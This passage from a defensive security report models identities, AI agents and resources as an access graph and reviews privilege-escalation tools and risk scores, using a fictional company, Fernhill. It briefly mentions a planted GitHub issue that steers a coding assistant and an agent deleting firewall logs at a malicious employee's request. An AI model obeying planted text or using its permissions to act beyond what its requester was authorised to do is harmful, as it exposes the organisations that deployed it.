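Popular projects may contain more code, which gives such a call more chances to appear. Whether or not that is the reason, a server's popularity doesn't justify leaving it out of the inventory.

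Reading source code shows what a server could try to do, but not what the operating system would allow or what the server has done. The sample is also small compared with the current number of servers, which Parkinson and colleagues, citing a recent count, put in the tens of thousands.

### Drawing the graph

The access graph shows how the identities in an inventory connect. Its nodes are identities (people, agents and service identities), the resources they act on, and the groups or roles they belong to. Each edge has a direction and a type, so it can be written as a triple (*u*, *t*, *v*), where *u* has a relationship of type *t* to *v*.

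| Edge | Joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| may read | An identity or group to a resource | The clerks' group may read orders |
| may change | An identity or group to a resource | The build runner may change the code |
| may act as | An identity to another identity | The scheduling agent may act as the build runner |
| belongs to | An identity to a group or role | Maya belongs to the clerks' group |
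| may give tasks to | An identity to an agent | The developer may give tasks to the scheduling agent |

An agent gets a node even if it has no account. The node for the coding assistant with the classic GitHub token would have a "may act as" edge to the programmer. If the assistant had a fine-grained token for one repository, it would have a "may read" edge to that repository instead, because the token does not give access to everything the programmer can reach.

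Credentials determine many of the edges. If an agent can read a file that contains another account's key, the graph needs a "may act as" edge from the agent to that account, even if nobody intended the access. The edge should record the credential so that whoever maintains the graph knows to delete the edge when the key expires. Tool servers are also nodes, and one that runs on a laptop without isolation needs a "may act as" edge to the laptop's user.

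The first four edge types would be enough for ordinary software. A payroll program does the same thing whoever starts it, so permission to start it gives a person little power. But a person who writes a request to an agent influences which of its permissions the agent uses and how it uses them.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee is outside the IT group that holds such privileges. A graph with only the first four edges would show no connection between the employee and the logs.

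Some people can give an agent tasks without authorisation. Invariant Labs' planted issue worked because the assistant read text from strangers. A cautious graph would therefore include a node for outsiders, with a "may give tasks to" edge to every agent that reads public issues, incoming mail or web pages. The edge means only that an outsider might succeed, because the model may not follow the planted text, and a service that checks the user's permissions as well as the agent's may reject the request.

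### Edges that join several nodes

That last check is hard to draw because an ordinary edge joins only two nodes, and the permission depends on three: Maya, the support assistant and the stock system. Maya may give tasks to the assistant, and the assistant may change stock levels, so the graph has a path from her to the stock system. But if the stock system checks both identities, she can't change stock levels through the assistant.

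A hypergraph allows one edge, called a hyperedge, to join any number of nodes. For example, a hyperedge labelled "read" that joins Maya, the assistant and the order system can represent that Maya and the assistant together may read orders. An ordinary graph can represent the same fact by adding a node for the grant and joining it to everything the grant involves, so the choice between them depends mostly on convenience and speed.

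*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) applies hypergraphs to cloud accounts. In its example, one hyperedge joins Alice to the developer role. Another, labelled "read", joins that role, a storage folder and the cloud provider's policy. Together they form a path from Alice to the folder. The researchers simulated up to 4,000 users and compared their method with an ordinary graph and with attribute-based access control, which decides access from properties such as a user's department.

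| Method, with 4,000 users | Size | Detection time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraph | 252,000 hyperedges | 0.12 seconds | 6% |
| Ordinary graph | 4,000 edges | 0.45 seconds | 8% |
| Attribute-based | 16 million edges | 1.2 seconds | 18% |

The hypergraph was the fastest, but its structure was about 60 times the size of the ordinary graph. There are reasons to doubt these figures. The policies were synthetic, and two of the four researchers work for Zetafence, a security vendor. The sizes match the paper's theoretical formulas (*n*, *n*^1.5 and *n*² for *n* = 4,000) almost exactly, which suggests that the researchers calculated them rather than measured them. The simulation gave each user one to five roles, which makes about 12,000 links between users and roles, too many for a graph of 4,000 edges. In a separate test with only 250 users, all three methods took longer than they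 did with 4,000, and the paper does not explain why.

The paper's formula for a user's permissions on a resource keeps only those that every relevant hyperedge shares, whereas cloud systems generally add separate grants together. Someone with one grant to read a folder and another to write to it has both permissions, but the formula would give neither. Hyperedges also have no direction, so one containing the scheduling agent and the build runner does not show which may act as the other.

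Saving a third of a second would hardly matter to a company that redraws its graph overnight. It is easier to build and check an ordinary graph with typed edges and extra nodes for the few permissions that depend on a pair.

### Fernhill's graph

Fernhill has four departments, and the example gives each of them three resources:

| Department | Resources |
|---|---|
| Finance | F1 invoices, F2 supplier payments, F3 accounts |
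| Engineering | E1 code, E2 build system, E3 web hosting |
| Customers | C1 orders, C2 customer records, C3 delivery calendar |
| Staff | H1 staff directory, H2 payroll, H3 contracts |

To keep the numbers small, the graph leaves out most of the staff and the support agent's access to mail and stock. It also does not yet separate reading a resource from changing it, so an identity "holds" a resource if it may do either.

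| Identity | Holds | Number held | Other edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | F1, F2, F3 | 3 | None |
| Build runner | E1, E2, E3 | 3 | None |
| Support agent | C1, C2 | 2 | None |
| Backup account | All twelve | 12 | None |
| Reporting agent | F1, E1, C1, H1 | 4 | None |
| Scheduling agent | C3 | 1 | May act as the invoice bot and the build runner |
| Developer | Nothing | 0 | May give tasks to the scheduling agent |

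The graph has 19 nodes, one for each of the seven identities and twelve resources. Departments are labels on the resources, and no identity in the example gets access through a group, so there are no "belongs to" edges. An edge links each identity to each resource it has access to, which makes 25 edges. Two "may act as" edges and one "may give tasks to" edge bring the total to 28.

The scheduling agent and the developer rank last by the access they hold directly. They are also the only two identities with edges to other identities, so they may be able to reach more than they hold directly.

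## Working out direct and indirect reach

Fernhill's graph has an edge for every resource an identity holds. Computer systems store policies rather than edges, so someone has to work out the edges from the policies. They can then find an identity's indirect reach by following edges from one identity to the next.

### How a service decides one request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, refuses a request from an ordinary identity unless a policy explicitly allows it, and a single deny rule that applies overrides any number of allow rules (AWS, 2025). An allow rule may be in the identity's own policy or in that of a group it belongs to.

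Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with the organisation at the top and projects below it. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* explains that a resource's effective allow policy is the union of its own policy and the one it inherits from its parent. A strict policy on one project therefore does not narrow access granted higher up. Narrowing that access requires a deny rule or a change to the original grant. Deny rules also pass down the tree, according to Google Cloud's *IAM policy types*.

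Boundaries and conditions can also limit a grant. A boundary sets the maximum permissions an identity can have but grants none by itself. A condition makes a rule apply only to certain requests, such as those from one network.

Suppose Fernhill keeps orders and customer records in one folder. Maya is in the clerks' group, which may read and change both, so she starts with four permissions. A boundary for clerks excludes changing orders, which leaves her with three. A deny rule blocks changes to customer records from outside the office network, so she has three permissions at her desk and two at home.

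Boundaries have exceptions. For most resources, the permissions of a user in a single AWS account come to

*O* ∩ (*R* ∪ (*I* ∩ *B*)) − *D*,

where *I* is what the user's own and group policies allow, *B* is the boundary, *R* is what the resources' own policies grant to that user by name, *O* is what the organisation-wide limits permit, and *D* is everything a deny rule blocks. *B* does not restrict *R*, so a storage folder whose policy names the user is open to that user even if the boundary leaves it out. An administrator who reads only the boundary will underestimate the user's access.

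### Checking every possible request

An administrator can test a policy by trying individual requests, but there are far too many to try them all. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows, which are those that match at least one allow rule and no deny rule. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then determine whether the policy allows any request of a given kind.

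Their example is a university folder that contains an exam and its answers. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. With *p* for the person, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource, policy Y becomes

*a* = read ∧ *r* is in the folder ∧ ¬(*p* = students ∧ *r* = answers).

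The solver finds no request that X allows and Y refuses, so Y is at least as permissive as X. It does find a request that Y allows and X refuses. Y lets a stranger from outside the university read the answers, probably because its author thought only about students.

The same comparison can check whether a policy follows a security rule. The administrator writes the rule as a second policy, for example one that allows reading only from the university's network, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows anything the second one doesn't.

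This catches errors that are easy to miss by eye. In another example from Backes and colleagues, a message queue accepts messages from anyone if their source is a particular topic. One version of this condition applies only when the request states a source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out, although the policy appears to permit only one sender.

Patterns with wildcards make the problem very hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), but Zelkova took less than 160 milliseconds on 99% of a million randomly chosen questions. It returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle, and a cautious reviewer should count that result as possible access.

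Zelkova analyses policies one at a time, and its separate answers can't simply be combined. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a role called Ace in one account and a storage folder called Photo in another. AWS allows Ace's request if Photo's policy grants access to Ace's whole account and Ace's own policy allows the request, but refuses it if either policy is missing. Yet Photo's policy, examined alone, never allows Ace anything, because it names the account and not the role.

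The researchers' tool handles this by evaluating Photo's policy twice, once as if the request came from Ace and once as if it came from Ace's account. In tests on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, it agreed with the real AWS engine every time. A separate program they wrote from AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. An outsider who computes access from a provider's documentation may inherit such mistakes. The engine's code is secret, so nobody outside Amazon can repeat the comparison in full.

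Barnett and colleagues report that the tool answers half of its questions within 182 milliseconds and that Amazon uses it to list everyone who can reach certain sensitive data. It was an internal service when they wrote, but customers can use IAM Access Analyzer, which summarises who has access to a resource. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020) describe the method it uses in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*.

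### Repeating until nothing changes

These tools establish what an identity may do under the policies as they stand. Some permissions let an identity gain others, by acting as another account or by changing a policy, and using them this way is privilege escalation. To include it, the calculation has to feed its own results back in:

```
controlled = {the starting identity}
reached    = {}
repeat
    add to reached every resource a controlled identity holds
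    add to controlled every identity, group or role that a
        controlled identity may act as, give tasks to or belongs to
until neither set grows
```

The calculation reaches a fixed point when another round adds nothing. This must happen eventually because the sets only grow and the graph is finite. The result is everything the identity could do over a series of steps, which may be more than it could do at any one moment.

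A program that keeps a list of newly added nodes visits each node and edge at most once, so the work for one identity is proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. For Fernhill, that is at most 19 + 28 = 47 steps per identity, or 329 for all seven. A company with 10,000 identities and a million edges would need about ten billion steps in the worst case, which is a reasonable overnight job for one computer.

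Only two of Fernhill's identities gain anything from the repetition:

| Identity | Resources at the start | After one round of following edges | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | 1 | 7 | 7 | – |
| Developer | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The scheduling agent starts with the delivery calendar. It can act as the invoice bot and the build runner, which hold three resources each, so it reaches seven in total. The developer starts with nothing, gains the calendar through the scheduling agent, and the other six resources a round later. The remaining identities reach only what they hold: three resources each for the invoice bot and the build runner, two for the support agent, twelve for the backup account and four for the reporting agent.

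The scheduling agent's reach of seven resources is more certain than the developer's. The agent has keys to both accounts and can use them whenever it runs, while the developer has to get a language model to use them, and the model might refuse. If Fernhill reruns the calculation without the "may give tasks to" edge, the scheduling agent still reaches seven resources and the developer reaches none. Keeping both results is useful because the difference between them shows how much of the developer's reach depends on the agent's judgement.

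### How permissions spread in a real cloud

Fernhill's edges are fixed, but in a real cloud an identity can create new ones. In *TAC* (2023, since revised), Hu, Khurshid and their colleagues tried to find every way this can happen on AWS. They read the documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations and sorted the ways of acquiring permissions into five categories.

| Category | Example | Templates |
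|---|---|---|
| Permission request | A user attaches a more generous policy to their own account | 15 |
| Permission delegation | A user updates a deployment service, which gives a program a more powerful role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | A user adds an account to a group and it receives the group's permissions | 6 |
| Code execution | A user replaces the code of a program that runs with greater permissions | 42 |
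| Credential takeover | A user creates a new key for somebody else's account | 7 |

Each of the 219 templates names a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that can make permissions flow between them. For example, permissions flow from a group to a user after someone calls the operation that adds the user to the group.

TAC draws every possible flow in a customer's configuration and marks each as enabled or disabled. It passes permissions along the enabled flows until nothing changes. If the identity under suspicion now holds a permission that would enable another flow, TAC enables that flow and passes permissions along again. It reports an escalation if the identity ends up with a specified target permission. To save work, it ignores permissions other than the target that can't enable any flow.

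The paper's running example is based on the 2019 breach that exposed over 100 million customer records at the bank Capital One. An attacker controlled a server whose role couldn't read the stored data but could assume a second role that could read it. A list of the server's direct permissions would have shown no access to the records.

Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three earlier tools on 533 configurations. A language model generated 500 of them, and people checked those. Another 31 came from a public training set, and two were real misconfigurations supplied by a security startup. Every configuration contained an escalation, so the test measured how many each tool missed.

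| Tool | Missed, of 500 generated | Missed, of 31 public | Missed, of 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

Of the earlier tools, PMapper failed because it follows only chains in which one user or role logs in as another, so it misses delegation, code execution and credential takeover. Pacu and Cloudsplaining failed because they look for short lists of known patterns, and both real cases involved chains of at least five steps.

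TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The language model generated the cases from much of the same AWS documentation and earlier research that went into the researchers' templates, so the cases were likely to contain escalations that TAC already covered. The paper describes these cases as close in scale to real ones, which is fair for the number of entities (an average of 137 against 204), but the real configurations had about 15 times as many connections. A tool that misses half of all real escalations would also still find two out of two a quarter of the time. The comparison with the older tools is more reliable because their gaps are built into their design. PMapper leaves out three of the five categories, and Pacu and Cloudsplaining cover only a small fraction of the operations in each.

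The researchers also state that TAC raises no false alarms because it reports only complete chains of steps. But their definition of a configuration includes entities, permissions and the relations between them but no deny rules or conditions, so a chain that works in their model might fail on AWS.

Most analyses took under a second, and the largest real configuration took up to 40 seconds. Someone has to add new templates as AWS adds services, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure would need their own.

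### When the customer reveals only part

TAC has a second mode for companies that don't want to give an outside auditor their whole configuration. The customer chooses which identities to disclose, under anonymous labels, and the tool presents questions such as "Does entity 6 hold permission 3?", which the customer can answer or decline. After each "yes", the tool repeats the fixed-point calculation with the new fact. A neural network trained on another 2,000 generated cases picks the question most likely to complete a chain.

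This mode missed 57% of the escalations in the generated test cases with ten questions and 27% with 100, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with the full configuration. The mode found all 31 public cases within 20 questions and both real cases within 60. Without training, the same network missed 65% of the generated cases even with 100 questions.

A simulator played the customer and declined questions at random. Real customers would presumably be most reluctant to answer questions about their most sensitive systems, where an escalation matters most. This mode is a sensible way to find problems under a confidentiality agreement, but with a miss rate of 27%, a clean result is poor evidence that a system has no problems.

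### Why the computed figure can be wrong

A missing edge makes computed reach too small, sometimes by a lot. Suppose an engineer pasted the backup account's key into the program behind Fernhill's build runner two years ago, and nobody recorded it. The build runner then reaches twelve resources instead of three, and the scheduling agent and the developer each reach twelve instead of seven.

Tool servers can also keep tokens. If Fernhill deletes the scheduling agent's key to the invoice bot, the graph shows that the agent can reach four resources. But the tool server that starts the invoice run may have saved a valid token. If so, the agent can still reach all seven resources through that server until the token expires or someone revokes it.

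A confused deputy can extend an identity's reach even when there is no credential to steal. Suppose Fernhill's backup program restores a copy of any file on request without checking who is asking. Any identity that can send the program a request can obtain the payroll, even if that identity can't log in as the backup account and isn't named in any payroll policy. An analyst can add an edge for this, but has to know how the program behaves, which no policy records.

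Agents add a complication because they can retain data after losing access to its source. If the reporting agent reads the staff directory in the morning and loses access at noon, the graph shows three resources in the afternoon, but the directory may still be in the agent's context, the text that the model works from. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session should keep a record of the kinds of access it has had, such as access to sensitive data, until someone discards that context. They acknowledge that this record can't track data the agent has passed to an unrelated identity.

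Access also changes between calculations. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) describes a service identity that currently has only read access but has repeatedly gained and lost full ownership. A snapshot would rate it as low-risk, while Parisel would rate it by the most powerful state in its recurring cycle. The paper reports such cycles in one large Azure installation. This history suggests that some person or process keeps granting ownership, which is worth tracing, though it doesn't prove that the identity can regain ownership at will.

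Ignoring conditions, by contrast, makes computed reach too large. Sitharaman and colleagues give an example in which a developer can assume a developer role, then a power-user role, and then open the production database. One remedy they suggest is to require approval for the step between the roles. A calculation that ignores conditions would still show the same path after that fix.

If the build runner's key at Fernhill worked only at night, when the scheduling agent starts its jobs, the agent would reach four resources by day and seven by night. Calculating its reach once with every condition met and once with every uncertain condition unmet would give a range for the access Fernhill knows about. Unrecorded credentials could put the true figure above that range, so seven is an estimate rather than an upper limit.

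### Drift: one integration, hundreds of customers

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 followed a chain that crossed several organisations. Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had given Drift an OAuth token to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customers' records.

Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to Salesloft's summary of the findings, the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attacker used the tokens from about 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators told reporters they knew of more than 700 potentially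 affected organisations.

The attacker then searched the exported data for further credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. This process follows the same steps as the fixed-point calculation, with the credentials found in each round giving access to the next set of accounts. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data, which included the text of customer support cases. It replaced the tokens and reported no sign of misuse.

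The attack extended beyond Salesforce. Google's group later found that the attacker had also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, and then warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

No customer could have computed the whole chain, because no customer's access graph would have contained Salesloft's GitHub account. A customer could still have started from Drift, assuming an attacker might control it. Salesforce would have appeared in the first round. The keys in the support cases would have appeared in the second, but only if somebody had already searched those cases for secrets and added the edges to the graph.

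## Scoring how broad and how powerful access is

Once Fernhill knows what each identity can reach, it has to decide which identities to examine first. Seven identities are easy to compare by eye, but a company with 10,000 needs a score to sort them by. Several scores are in use, and they often rank the same identities differently.

### The share of access used

The simplest measure is the share of access used, which is the number of permissions an identity exercised during a stated period divided by the number it had. Over 90 days, Fernhill's reporting agent used two of its four resources (50%). The scheduling agent used four of the seven it can reach (57%): the delivery calendar and the build runner's three resources. The invoice bot, build runner, support agent and backup account used everything they have. The developer has no direct access, so the share can't be calculated.

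The scheduling agent's figure depends on whether Fernhill divides by the access granted directly to the agent or by everything the agent can reach. The agent's only direct access is to the delivery calendar, which it uses, so dividing by granted access would give 100%. The figure reflects the agent's unused key to the invoice bot's account only if Fernhill divides by reach.

The length of the window matters just as much. Suppose a task recurs at a fixed interval and the window starts on a random day. If the interval is longer than the window, the chance of missing the task is

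1 − window / interval.

A 45-day window misses a quarterly task about half the time, while a 90-day window almost always catches it. Even a 90-day window misses a yearly task, such as closing the accounts, 75% of the time. Microsoft's *Release notes archive* records that Defender for Cloud, its cloud-security product, moved from 45 days to 90 in December 2025. Defender also stopped classing identities less than 90 days old as inactive, because their activity record is too short to show what access they need.

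Some necessary permissions are not used at regular intervals. If Fernhill had an account for restoring lost files, it would show 0% use until a file needed restoring, and removing its access on that evidence would be a bad mistake. A longer window helps with annual tasks, but if the window is a year, a permission that an identity stopped needing in January still looks used in December. An agent's tasks vary from day to day, so a single odd request can also make a permission look used long after the agent needed it.

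Using access also doesn't prove that it's needed. If an agent chooses a more powerful tool than its task requires, that counts as use, and so does anything an intruder does with a stolen key. A low share is a reason to ask the owner about the access, but a high share doesn't show that the access is appropriate. Fernhill's backup account, for example, scores 100% even though it can read all of the company's data.

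### What large measurements found

The best-known measurement comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments across the three largest clouds. Identities used 1% of their permissions, and workload identities, which belong to programs and machines, used under 5%. More than 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days.

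The 1% figure is less shocking than it sounds, because over half the identities in Microsoft's data were "super admins" with every permission on every resource, and the clouds offered more than 40,000 permissions between them. An administrator would have to perform 400 different kinds of operation to reach 1%. The share can also fall even if nobody changes their behavior, because a grant of every permission includes any the provider adds later. Microsoft counted more than 51,000 permissions the next year, so the same 400 operations would come to about 0.8%. The figure is good evidence that companies hand out blanket grants, but a poor estimate of how much unused access an ordinary, deliberately configured account has.

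Earlier figures measured slightly different things. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. According to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*, the security company Permiso found that users and roles overall used 5.3% of their permissions in 2022, while products that companies install to check their cloud security used 11%. Microsoft and Permiso both sell products in this area, and the customers they measure may not be typical.

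The highest figure is from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (2022), which Parkinson and colleagues cite. They found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, were over-privileged. This is the share of workflows with any excess permissions, not the share of permissions that are excess, so a workflow with one surplus permission counts the same as a workflow with a hundred. At Fernhill, two of the six identities with access (33%) have some they don't use, but only five of their 31 identity-resource pairs (16%) are unused.

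The latest measurement of comparable size appears to be Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, which covers 209 million identities in its customers' clouds during 2023. These identities used 2% of their permissions, and workload identities used 3%. Microsoft does not say whether these figures are averages over identities or totals over all permissions. The change from 1% to 2% is too small to read much into, especially as the share of workload identities that were inactive fell from 80% to 40% in the same year.

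No equivalent seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, partly because Microsoft has retired the product that collected the data. All these figures therefore describe conventional software and people, mostly before companies deployed AI agents in large numbers. The 2026 test of 11 agents that Parkinson and colleagues cite measured which tools the agents chose in set scenarios, not what share of their access they left unused at work. It is reasonable to expect agents to leave much of their access unused, because one grant has to serve many tasks, but nobody appears to have measured this at scale.

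### The Permission Creep Index

An unused permission to read a lunch menu matters less than an unused permission to delete a database. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index tried to account for this with a score from 0 to 100 that combined two things: the high-risk permissions an identity had but did not use, and the number of resources it had access to. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* counts the ability to modify or delete information as high-risk. It sets the bands as follows:

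| Band | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–33 | Few high-risk permissions, all permissions in use, few resources |
| Medium | 34–67 | Some high-risk permissions in use, or a medium number of resources |
| High | 68–100 | Many unused high-risk permissions and many resources |

The page lists these factors but gives no formula for combining them, so an outsider can't check a score. Fernhill's backup account fits none of the descriptions. It uses all its permissions and can't modify anything, which suggests a low score, but it has access to every resource. The bands also differ slightly between documents, as a score of 67 is medium here but high in Microsoft's *permissionsCreepIndex resource type*, which documents the same index for programmers.

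Microsoft reported in 2024 that customers who had used the product since 2022 had improved their index by 21 points. An index of unused permissions improves whenever somebody removes unused permissions, so this is evidence that customers removed some, but not that they had fewer breaches.

Microsoft has largely retired the index. It stopped selling Entra Permissions Management, the product behind the index, on 1 April 2025. Goldstein (2025), in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, gave 1 October as the target date for the product's retirement, and the product's documentation later listed 1 November. Microsoft at first promised to keep supporting the index within Defender for Cloud, but in December 2025 it announced that Defender would replace the index with rules based on recent activity. Under the new rules, an identity counts as inactive if it has not used its assigned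 roles, even if it has signed in.

According to the Microsoft release notes, the new rules no longer check for inactive serverless and compute identities on AWS, which belong to programs and machines in the cloud. Many agents run under such identities, so a company that relies on Defender would need another way to find inactive ones.

Microsoft recommended that customers move to a product from Delinea, which offers its own "permissions creep index (PCI)/risk score". Anyone comparing an old score with a new one should first check whether both are calculated the same way.

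### Parisel's control score

*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) proposes two scores with published formulas, and an open-source tool, Silhouette, calculates both. The scores apply to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which arranges everything in a tree. The root is the tenant, which is the whole organisation. Management groups are below it and can contain other management groups, followed by subscriptions, resource groups, resources and parts of resources.

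The first score covers control permissions, which let an identity configure systems, for example by switching off an audit log or weakening encryption. Each type of permission has a weight that depends on where in the tree it applies:

| Level | Read | Action | Write | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 9 | 90 | 600 | 900 |
| Management group | 8 | 80 | 500 | 800 |
| Subscription | 7 | 70 | 400 | 700 |
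| Resource group | 6 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| Resource | 4 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Part of a resource | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The score is the sum of the identity's highest weight in the last two columns, its highest weight for actions and its highest weight for reading. An administrator with every permission on a subscription scores 700 + 70 + 7 = 777. An identity with write, action and read permissions there, but no blanket grant of every permission, scores 477. The maximum is 999, for an administrator of the whole tenant. If an identity belongs to groups, the score uses the highest weight of each type from any of them.

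The three digits make the score easy to read. A score of 346 means writing at the level of a resource group, actions on a resource, and reading in a resource group. The score can be decoded because it takes only one weight of each type and gives each type its own decimal place. Parisel incorrectly attributes this to the weights being super-increasing, which means that each is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones. In the write column, 300 equals 100 + 200, and 400 is less than 100 + 200 + 300. The action and read weights also fail at their third terms. This mistake has no practical effect. The paper also lists 690 as "tenant-level read-only", which should score 9. By the table, 690 means write and action permissions across the tenant.

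A more serious problem is that the score records only maxima. Suppose Fernhill keeps each department's systems in a separate Azure subscription. An administrator of one subscription scores 777, the same as an administrator of all four or of two hundred. Parisel acknowledges this and plans a finer version. The ordering can even be wrong, since an identity that administers a management group containing one subscription scores 888, more than an administrator of two hundred subscriptions.

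Parisel also chose the weights by judgement, without estimating harm. The smallest write weight (100) is greater than the largest action and read weights combined (99), so permission to change part of one resource outranks permission to perform actions and read settings across the entire tenant. This order is often sensible, but it should be reversed if one of those tenant-wide actions hands out passwords or keys. The differences between scores don't mean much either. Going from 777 to 477 reduces the score by 300 and going from 477 to 377 by 100, but nothing shows that the first change is three times as valuable.

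The score's worst omission is permission to assign roles. In the paper's examples, a score of 000 means no control permissions "except IAM roles management". An identity that can assign any role in the tenant could make itself an administrator and go from 000 to 999 in one step. A company that uses this score should separately check who can assign roles and rank those identities first, whatever their scores.

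### Parisel's data score

The second score covers data permissions, which give access to the contents of systems. It measures how far apart in the tree an identity's access extends, because companies often use management groups to separate things like countries, business units, or test and live systems. For any two permissions, the calculation finds their lowest common parent, the deepest point in the tree that contains both. If *d* is the depth of that parent, the pair scores

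impact / 2^(2*d* + 1).

Impact is 1 for reading or writing alone, and 2 for both or for a grant of everything. The identity's score is the highest score of any pair. If an identity has only one permission, its score is the depth of that permission.

| Lowest common parent | Reading or writing | Both |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant (*d* = 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| One level down (*d* = 1) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two levels down (*d* = 2) | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

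An identity that reads two subscriptions whose only common ancestor is the root therefore scores 0.5, and one that also writes to them scores 1. If the subscriptions share a management group one level below the root, the scores are 0.125 and 0.25. Each further level down divides the score by four.

Suppose Fernhill puts the Finance and Staff subscriptions in one management group and Engineering and Customers in another. The support agent, reporting agent and backup account only read data, while the other identities also change it. The calculation can use either the access each identity holds or its reach, including what it can do through other identities:

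| Identity | Resources reached | Score from what it holds | Score from its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Invoice bot | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Build runner | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Reporting agent | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup account | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scheduling agent | 7 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Developer | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The score works well for the reporting agent, which has only four resources but has them in four departments, so a thief who took its key would learn something about every part of the company. The scheduling agent's score depends on the input. It looks as harmless as the invoice bot when scored on what it holds, but it gets the highest possible score when scored on what it can reach, because it can change both the invoices and the code. Parisel's method includes permissions that come through groups but does not follow keys from one identity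 to another, so Fernhill would have to do that itself.

Like the control score, this score doesn't account for quantity. The backup account reads three times as many resources as the reporting agent and scores the same. Within a subscription, the calculation treats access to one resource as access to all of them, on the grounds that the exposure is usually equivalent. At Fernhill, an agent that reads the staff directory would therefore score the same as one that reads the payroll. The score also depends on how the tree is structured. If Fernhill moved all four subscriptions into a single management group, the reporting agent's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the agent would keep all its access.

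The formula can also raise an identity's score when its access is cut, because it bases impact only on the permission nearer the root, or on both if they are level. Suppose an identity can read a whole management group and has full access to one subscription in a different group. The read permission is nearer the root, so the impact is 1 and the score is 0.5. If an administrator narrows the read permission to a single subscription, the two permissions become level, the full access counts, and the score doubles to 1. Using the higher impact of the two permissions, wherever they are in the tree, would fix this but would sometimes overstate a powerful permission on a small part of the tree.

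The same rule breaks a mathematical claim. Parisel offers a proof that the pair score is an ultrametric, a measure of distance in which two points are never further apart than the larger of their distances to any third point. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025) makes the same claim. It's true of the formula without the impact factor. To extend it, the proof supposes that one pair's score is greater than the scores of the other two pairs. It notes that those two scores can't exceed a certain ceiling, and concludes that the first score must be above the ceiling. That doesn't follow. (0.8 is greater than 0.5, and 0.5 is below a ceiling of 1, but 0.8 is not above 1.)

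Three permissions in three separate management groups are enough for a counterexample:

- A: read a whole management group.
- B: do everything in one subscription.
- C: read one subscription.

A, B and C meet only at the root. A is nearer the root than B or C, so the pairs A–B and A–C each have an impact of 1 and score 0.5. B and C are at the same depth and B allows everything, so B–C scores 1. The scores therefore don't form an ultrametric, in which B–C could score at most 0.5.

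The identity's overall score is still usable, because any finite list of pairs has a highest score whether or not the scores form an ultrametric. However, a program has to compare every pair to find it. In an ultrametric, the program could compare any one permission with each of the others and be sure of finding the maximum. Here, a program that started from A would report 0.5 and miss the 1. Comparing every pair for an identity with 100 permissions takes 4,950 comparisons, which is trivial.

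### Multiplying access by time

Both of Parisel's scores describe access at one moment, so neither distinguishes a key that always works from one that works for half an hour a night. Parisel tries to address this limitation in a later study of recurring changes.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a measure called authority-time, as part of a scheme in which agents borrow access for limited periods. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing settings or other people's access. They add up the weights of all the access an agent holds beyond a small permanent baseline, then multiply the total by how long the agent holds that access.

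The baseline for Fernhill's scheduling agent is the delivery calendar. Its two keys add write access to six resources, with a total weight of 18. Permanent access comes to 18 × 24 = 432 weight-hours a day. Limiting the keys to half an hour each night would reduce that by 98%, to 9 weight-hours. Under either arrangement, the data score calculated from the agent's reach would be 1 whenever the keys worked.

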